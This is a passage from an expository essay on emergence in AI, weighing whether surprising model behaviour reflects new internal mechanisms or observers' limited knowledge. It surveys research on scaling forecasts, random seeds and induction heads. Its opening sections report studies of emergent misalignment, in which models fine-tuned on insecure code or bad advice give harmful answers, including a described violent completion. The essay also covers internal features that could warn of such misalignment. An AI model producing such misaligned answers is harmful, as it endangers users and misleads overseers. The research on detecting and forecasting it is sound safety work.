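In this explanation the machine plays an important part, but the mechanism is less new than the behaviour, because the harmful training seems to have strengthened a feature the model already had. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to the features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. If they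 are right, the bad behaviour comes from human writing that anyone could have read, though the connection to insecure code was hidden in the model.

### Is there one persona?

Li and colleagues, who predicted which prompts would draw the worst answers by measuring the prompts' distance from the training examples, think talk of personas is misleading. They compared the directions in which different kinds of harmful training shift a model's activations. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, bad medical advice and bad financial advice scored 0.77 on average in one model. Bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. When they removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice, that model became more misaligned.

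They also rewrote the training examples in a different format, for instance by turning medical advice into a program that gave the same bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%, although the content hadn't changed. When they instructed an ordinary model to be evil, its answers didn't tend to be worse on prompts closer to the training examples. They conclude that harmful training doesn't switch the whole model to an evil character.

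This is a good objection to the idea of a single malicious character inside the model, but a weaker objection to what Wang and colleagues found. They also reported that different training data activated different combinations of features, and that insecure code produced the most unusual combination. Several features could contribute to misalignment in different proportions without forming a consistent character. "Persona" may be a human label that only roughly fits the network.

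Other researchers doubt that the effect is stable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that models drifted in and out of misalignment during training, and that their internal representations shifted back and forth whether the models were getting better or worse. It suggests that part of the effect may come from superficial properties of the data and from how researchers score the answers.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested how common the effect is. They trained 12 open models on both secure and insecure code, then had them complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described confronting the person with a gun after training on insecure code. They counted a model as misaligned only if its answers were significantly worse after insecure code than after secure code.

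By this standard, they reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs. These two had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, and no model with fewer than 200 billion was consistently misaligned. Under the definition by scale, this would make emergent misalignment an emergent property. But the size at which it appears seems to depend on the training data. Turner and colleagues found that a model with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time after other kinds of harmful training.

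In most cases, the open models had learned to write insecure code well before they became misaligned. On average, they had learned 93% of the skill when their other answers were last normal. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore call the misalignment an avoidable result of training for too long. They also found that models that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more, and suggest that the training erodes good behaviour instead of creating something new. That fits the view that the harmful material was already there, although they acknowledge that some models may be more sensitive to further training of any kind.

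### Could anyone have seen it coming?

Researchers have since found several warning signs of misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into otherwise correct training data. With only 5% harmful examples, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active, while the model still scored 0% on their test for misalignment. Visible misalignment appeared only when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. An observer monitoring the feature would therefore have had a warning before the model's answers showed any misalignment.

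Other signs are available before the harmful training starts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions could predict how well aligned its answers would be after that training. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicts failures before training from the training data, the model and the situation in which people will test it, and does significantly better than chance. It aims to let developers correct the data before they create a misaligned model.

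Like the distances that Li and colleagues measured, these methods use information that researchers could have collected before 2025, but all of them came after Betley and colleagues had shown what to look for. Wang and colleagues say that their own search was relatively easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour and had questions that reliably produced it. But even when they looked only at the training data, the toxic persona feature and three features for sarcasm were among the 100 that changed most. Somebody studying that list in advance might have become suspicious, but would still have had to work out which of the 100 mattered.

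### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

None of these failures required a machine to be cleverer than its observers. An educated person can check the answers to most of the questions that Vafa and colleagues used, and anyone can see that muffins shouldn't contain antifreeze. The more literal version of the gap view, that people can't follow the machine because its abilities exceed theirs, needs a different kind of example.

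Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) asked whether it had learned anything that the best human players didn't know but could be taught. They compared the lines of play AlphaZero preferred with ones it had considered and rejected, and looked for directions in its activations that separated the two. They treated each direction as a possible concept.

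They then kept only the concepts that were both new and teachable. A concept counted as new if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games, and as teachable if it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves after training on a few example positions.

Four of the world's best grandmasters took part in the final test. They first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied the moves AlphaZero would have played and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions.

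Four people is a very small sample. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would still have improved one time in 16, and practice could also have helped. If they did learn from AlphaZero, they had lacked a theory, in the sense of useful concepts, and examples were enough to supply part of one. Their difficulty with these concepts was therefore not a permanent limit of the human mind. The same may be true of a famous move by AlphaGo, an earlier program that played the board game Go. Lin writes that experts thought a professional would be extremely unlikely to play move 37 of its game against Lee Sedol, but that professionals later adopted the idea.

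However, Schut and colleagues filtered out concepts that a weaker program couldn't learn from examples, so the grandmasters never saw them. AlphaZero might have other concepts that no person could learn, or that take thousands of examples to learn. The experiment shows that people can close part of the gap between AlphaZero and the best players, but it doesn't measure how large that part is.

### Proofs that nobody has followed yet

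In mathematics, people can check that an answer is right without understanding why, whereas the grandmasters had to do both together. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many of them came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or a model writes the theorem and every step of its proof in Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the ones before it, even if no mathematician has understood the argument yet.

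Suppose such a proof runs to thousands of lines and no person has read it. Mathematicians have all the information, and the computer has already checked the proof, but they may not understand why it works. Understanding this would tell them whether the method could solve other problems. Even without it, they have very good evidence that the result is correct. With AlphaZero, by contrast, people could check a chess concept only by playing it out or relying on another strong program.

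Lean confirms that a proof establishes the theorem as written in Lean, but someone still has to make sure that this is the theorem people care about. For example, Lean will accept a proof that every whole number both greater than 5 and less than 5 is prime, because there are no such numbers. A mistake in a long definition can also leave a theorem that applies to nothing, and it is much harder to spot.

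OpenAI says that results without a formal proof could contain errors, so mathematicians still have to check those by reading them. Even for the formal proofs, specialists have to judge whether the results are new and how much they matter, which no proof checker can do. The release also does not show that any of the arguments is beyond human understanding. Hardly anyone had had time to read them when OpenAI published them, and a proof that nobody has followed yet may become clear to a specialist after a few weeks.

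## Tests that could separate the two explanations

Researchers can separate the two explanations by changing either the observer or the model while keeping the other fixed. They can give the observer more information, a better theory or more computing time to study the same model, just as a specialist can come to understand a proof after working on it for a few weeks. Or they can keep the forecasting method fixed and change the model.

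Measuring surprise isn't enough to separate the two explanations. In the example of Ana and Ben, the number of bits changed both when the forecaster changed and when the model did. Researchers also have to find out whether the behaviour depends on an internal structure that smaller or earlier models lack.

| What changes | The gap view predicts | The novelty view predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The observer | Surprise falls, and the better explanation involves no new structure in the model | Surprise may fall, but the behaviour still depends on a new structure |
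| The model | Forecasts fail where the method leaves something out, and the models all work in much the same way | Some models have a structure that others lack, and altering it changes the behaviour |

Both views allow surprise to fall as the observer improves, so a successful forecast doesn't decide between them on its own.

### A forecast made before training ended

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early attempt to improve the observer. The company wanted to predict how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. For a model trained with computation C, it assumed that

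average of −log(pass rate) = α · C^(−k).

The pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, and α and k are positive numbers fitted to the small models. A curve of this kind would have predicted GPT-3's addition scores fairly well in hindsight, but OpenAI recorded its forecasts for GPT-4 before that model's training ended.

The researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

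The method works only if every small model solves each problem at least once in many attempts, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. It can therefore predict how an ability will improve, but not when one will first appear. A new ability would have been most likely to appear on the 15 problems that OpenAI left out.

OpenAI also gives an example of a task that remained hard to predict, Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this task than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did well, so extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

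### Forecasting from other models' scores

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, improved the observer by using many more models. They point out that a chart of five models spread over many orders of magnitude can seem to show a jump where the real curve is steep but smooth. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks.
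2. Summarise each model's scores in three numbers, S. These account for about 97% of the variation between models, and the first number, a sort of general ability, accounts for nearly 80%.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve, score = σ(w · S + b), to the weaker models. Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and w and b are fitted numbers.
4. Use the curve to predict the scores of the stronger models.

They tested the curve on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They usually fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more computation than Meta's Llama-2-7B, and tested it on the other 30. For the arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of that computation, because too many models below the usual cutoff were already close to perfect.

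The predictions were accurate, and Ruan and colleagues could often locate the steep part of the curve from models that did only slightly better than chance. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters, and found that the formulas still predicted well.

The method needs a strong model's scores on the standard benchmarks to predict its score in Persian, so somebody has to build the model first. Predictions from training computation alone were much less accurate. The result shows that abilities which seem to appear out of nowhere tend to improve along with ordinary ones, but not whether high-scoring models subtract in the same way as low-scoring ones.

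### Making an ability appear early

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried the harder problem of predicting an ability when every available model scores near chance. Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, makes an ability appear in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data makes it appear in weaker models still. The researchers used this pattern to estimate how capable a model must be to show the ability without fine-tuning.

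They took saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters from different points in its training and fine-tuned them on varying amounts of data. For each amount D, they estimated the pre-training loss E at which scores start to rise above chance, and fitted the formula

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C.

They then reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave a forecast for models without fine-tuning. They checked this forecast against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which had acquired the abilities during ordinary training.

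On all four benchmarks, the forecast came within 0.1 of the true loss. For MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Snell and colleagues needed only models trained with 1/4.3 of the computation at which the ability first appeared. The factor was 3.9 for mathematical word problems, 2.3 for a grammar test and 1.9 for common-sense questions. These factors are much smaller than OpenAI's 1,000, though OpenAI's small models could already solve the problems occasionally.

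An error of 0.1 in loss can also correspond to a large difference in model size. In a separate forecast, Snell and colleagues estimated that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would start to solve a set of hard programming problems at a loss about 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter version. They calculated that this would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check the forecast because Meta released no LLaMA 2 model of that size.

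Snell and colleagues don't know why the method works. Fine-tuning may bring out an ability the small model already had, or it may speed up an internal change that would otherwise happen only in a larger model. The forecast would be equally good either way, but only the second explanation would support the novelty view. To find out which is right, researchers would have to look for the mechanism in the small model before fine-tuning.

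### Why many forecasts still fail

A forecaster may know how a model's loss will fall but be unable to predict its exam score. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced this problem through the calculation of a multiple-choice score in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five model families and 12 benchmarks.

The calculation starts with the probability the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On a benchmark of school science questions, this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. The next step keeps only the probabilities of the options on offer and rescales them to add up to 1. After that, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

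Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If it divides the rest equally among three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability the model will give to every option. Errors in these predictions don't cancel out when scores are averaged over many questions, and using the Brier score doesn't remove them either.

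Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of the correct and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow, so it might be possible to forecast the wrong ones separately. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. A computer given only the curve for the correct option would therefore have as much trouble predicting the wrong ones as a person would.

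Later work hasn't produced a reliable general method. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on predicting task performance from loss. They found that, after a suitable transformation, the data closely fit a straight line in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

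Forecasters have more success when they hold more conditions constant. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a 2025 study found that models with the same pre-training loss had matching abilities even when they differed in size or design, as long as they had the same training data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method that predicts the loss on one body of text from the loss on another, for models with up to about 20 times the training computation. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) forecasts benchmark results from computation without using the loss.

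Post-training is another complication. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which post-training brought out hidden abilities and left models with similar training computation performing very differently. Someone who knows only how much computation was used to train a model lacks information that its developer has.

These forecasts all compare one model with another. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) comes closer to keeping the model fixed, because it predicts a model's behaviour on a very large number of untried prompts. It estimates how likely each test prompt is to draw out a given behaviour, then extrapolates from the highest probabilities. A tester who has seen no failures can therefore estimate the risk of one in the same, unchanged model.

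### The same training, with different results

Researchers can also keep the observer's information fixed and vary something in the model that the observer doesn't know. The random seed, a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the network's starting weights and the order of its training data, is a convenient choice.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 networks of each size, differing only in the random seed. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed, with few networks in between.

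Zhao and colleagues replaced the share of perfect answers with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any one token in an answer. The two groups remained, so the scoring didn't create them.

The share of successful networks generally rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trains only one network of each size would probably see a jump. Suppose the chance of success is 10%, 40%, 60% and 90% at four increasing sizes. The most likely result is two failures followed by two successes. 68% of researchers would see a single clean jump from failure to success, though not all at the same size.

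Both sides of the argument over scale are partly wrong. The jump is real, since each network either can or can't add the longer numbers, but the size at which one team happens to see it has no special importance. Zhao and colleagues did find a sharp limit at much smaller sizes. In a counting task, no one-layer network could handle longer sequences than it had seen in training, however wide it was.

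They found similar groups in two tests with language:

- **Exam questions.** They replaced the last layers of a language model with 500 million parameters by random weights, and trained it further on a mixture of 90% news text and 10% MMLU questions. Across 80 seeds, some models scored almost nothing and others at least 25%. Under the same treatment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters always scored around the level of guessing or above.
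- **English questions.** They trained networks to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves "does" to the front, while a simpler one moves the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". The question examples in the training data fitted both rules. Most of the six-layer networks applied the correct rule every time, but a few always applied the wrong one.

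Guessing on the exam earns 25%, so a model that scores almost nothing has failed to give answers in the required format. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the seed seems to have determined whether the models learned that format, not how much of the material they learned.

Seeds also matter in more ordinary training. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The differences remained substantial when the models received the same data in the same order and only their starting weights varied.

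### What differs inside the networks

Zhao and colleagues showed that networks with the same training can have different abilities, but they didn't identify the mechanism. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a mechanism in Pythia, a set of open language models with copies saved throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each.

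In one test, the models had to complete a repeated sequence. All ten models with 160 million parameters learned to do this, as did all ten of the largest models, but some of the smaller ones never did. The models that succeeded did so at different points in training, and larger models succeeded earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose abruptly.

Baherwani and colleagues compared each model just before and just after the rise. Before it, the relevant attention heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterwards, some attended to the previous token and others to the token the model needed to copy. They then ran the earlier version of the model with the later version's attention patterns in 16 heads, which recovered most of the improvement without further training.

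So the earlier model already had much of what it needed but wasn't attending to the right places. This is good evidence for a new mechanism, although Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads because they had the largest effect on the test. Changing other heads, or testing on many more sequences, would show how general the mechanism is.

They also trained a small transformer on an artificial task in which each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits. The loss fell in sudden steps, and at each step the network learned which inputs mattered for one output. When the researchers steered its attention towards the right inputs from the start, the loss fell smoothly and almost at once. The forecaster's measure was the same in both cases, so the sudden steps came from the difficulty of learning which inputs to attend to.

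### Would a cleverer observer have known?

Suppose that half of the networks of a certain size learn to add long numbers. A forecaster who knows everything about the training except the random seed can do no better than give each network a probability of 1/2 of learning to do so. The forecaster's average surprise is then 1 bit per network. This is true of a brilliant mathematician, a beginner who has read that the success rate is a half, and a computer with unlimited power, because none of them can deduce the seed.

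Anyone who has the seed can learn the outcome by repeating the training, provided the hardware rounds numbers in the same way. The surprise then falls from 1 bit to 0. The unpredictability is still relative to what the observer knows, which fits the gap view, but greater human intelligence would not have removed it. It might also be possible to predict the outcome without repeating the training, if some feature of the starting weights indicates which networks will succeed.

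Researchers can test how much of a difficulty in forecasting is specific to humans by giving machines the same task. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) compared human experts with language models at predicting which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. Twenty-five specialists, in teams of five, made predictions for 45 difficult pairs, and each team spent more than 45 minutes in total on a prediction. The paper hypothesised that language models could do better than such experts. But leading models of the time, used without special preparation, did no better than guessing on the general task, even with a program to look up related papers. The paper attributes this to how people used the models.

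A machine that won such a contest would show that people had overlooked something in the descriptions. It still couldn't predict which of two networks that differed only in their random seeds would learn to add, unless it was given the seeds or a record of some of the training.

A researcher would have to compare two finished networks to explain why one can add long numbers and the other can't. Knowing the seed wouldn't explain the difference.

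### Predictable, therefore not new?

A predictable change can still produce something new, so a good forecast is not in itself evidence against novelty. The freezing of water, mentioned earlier, is predictable, but it reorganises the molecules. They stop sliding past one another, and each one vibrates around a fixed place in a repeating lattice, which makes the ice rigid.

If a physicist who had never seen ice correctly deduced its lattice from the forces between water molecules, the lattice would be just as real, and liquid water would still lack it. The lattice is therefore a new property even if people normally predict freezing only because they have seen it before.

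Very clean water can stay liquid well below 0 °C until a small crystal happens to form, and nobody can predict exactly when this will happen in a particular droplet. Two droplets at −10 °C may therefore differ, one liquid and one frozen, much like Zhao's networks. The ice has the same crystal lattice whether or not anybody could predict when it would form.

The formation of induction heads in language models is comparable to predictable freezing. An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated pattern. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, the head makes the model more likely to predict B. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a model early in training gets no benefit from having seen the pattern earlier in the text. Induction heads then form within a short period, during which the model also becomes much better at in-context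 learning.

Earlier studies had put this period anywhere from 64 million to a few billion tokens into training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that most of the variation follows from two settings that developers choose in advance. If B is the number of texts a model processes before each update of its weights, and C is the length of each text in tokens, the heads form after about

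N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38 tokens.

This gives about 46 million tokens for 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, and about 410 million for 512 texts of the same length. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to completed training runs, so the correlation doesn't come from forecasts made in advance. But when they repeated six combinations of settings with two more seeds, the results barely changed. The formula is also limited, because induction heads never formed with texts of 16 tokens or fewer.

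Somebody with this formula can predict when an induction head will form without knowing how one works. When it forms, the model still gains a mechanism that it lacked earlier in training, even though the timing was no surprise.

### Unpredictable, therefore new?

The opposite inference, that an unpredictable behaviour must come from something new, fails for a pseudorandom number generator. Here is a tiny one: multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from a seed of 7, it produces

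6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, …

Anyone who knows the rule can predict each number from the one before, so this generator would be useless for keeping secrets. In a stronger generator of the kind described earlier, the seed is the secret key. The numbers should look like coin tosses to any efficient observer who lacks the seed, but the same observer could predict all of them if given it.

But the generator applies the same rule for the millionth number as for the first, so it doesn't organise itself as it runs. A different seed changes the numbers but not the rule. An observer might be surprised by every digit even though no new mechanism has formed.

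Programs that train neural networks use pseudorandom number generators to choose the starting weights, so a forecaster may lack the seed both when predicting a generator's output and when predicting a network's behaviour. A different seed gives a generator another string of the same kind, but it can give a network a different way of doing the task. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by examining the machines, but not by measuring how hard the results are to predict from outside.

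### Placing the cases

The table below gives an example of each combination of surprise and mechanism. Better information for the observer can change a case's column, but only evidence about the model's internals can change its row. The lower row's label includes "known" because researchers may not have found the mechanism yet.

| | Surprising | Not surprising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **New mechanism** | A small Pythia model learns to complete a repeated sequence, and the forecaster doesn't know the seed. This would become unsurprising if a measurement early in training showed which models would succeed. | Induction heads form, and the forecaster knows the number and length of the texts per update. This would become surprising if the heads formed at a very different time from the one the formula gives. |
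| **No new mechanism known** | GPT-4o gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects after training on insecure code, apparently through features it already had. This would move up if researchers found that the answers depend on a circuit missing from the original GPT-4o. | GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own code matches a forecast from models with at most 1/10,000 of its computation. This would move up if researchers traced part of the improvement to a structure missing from the smaller models. |
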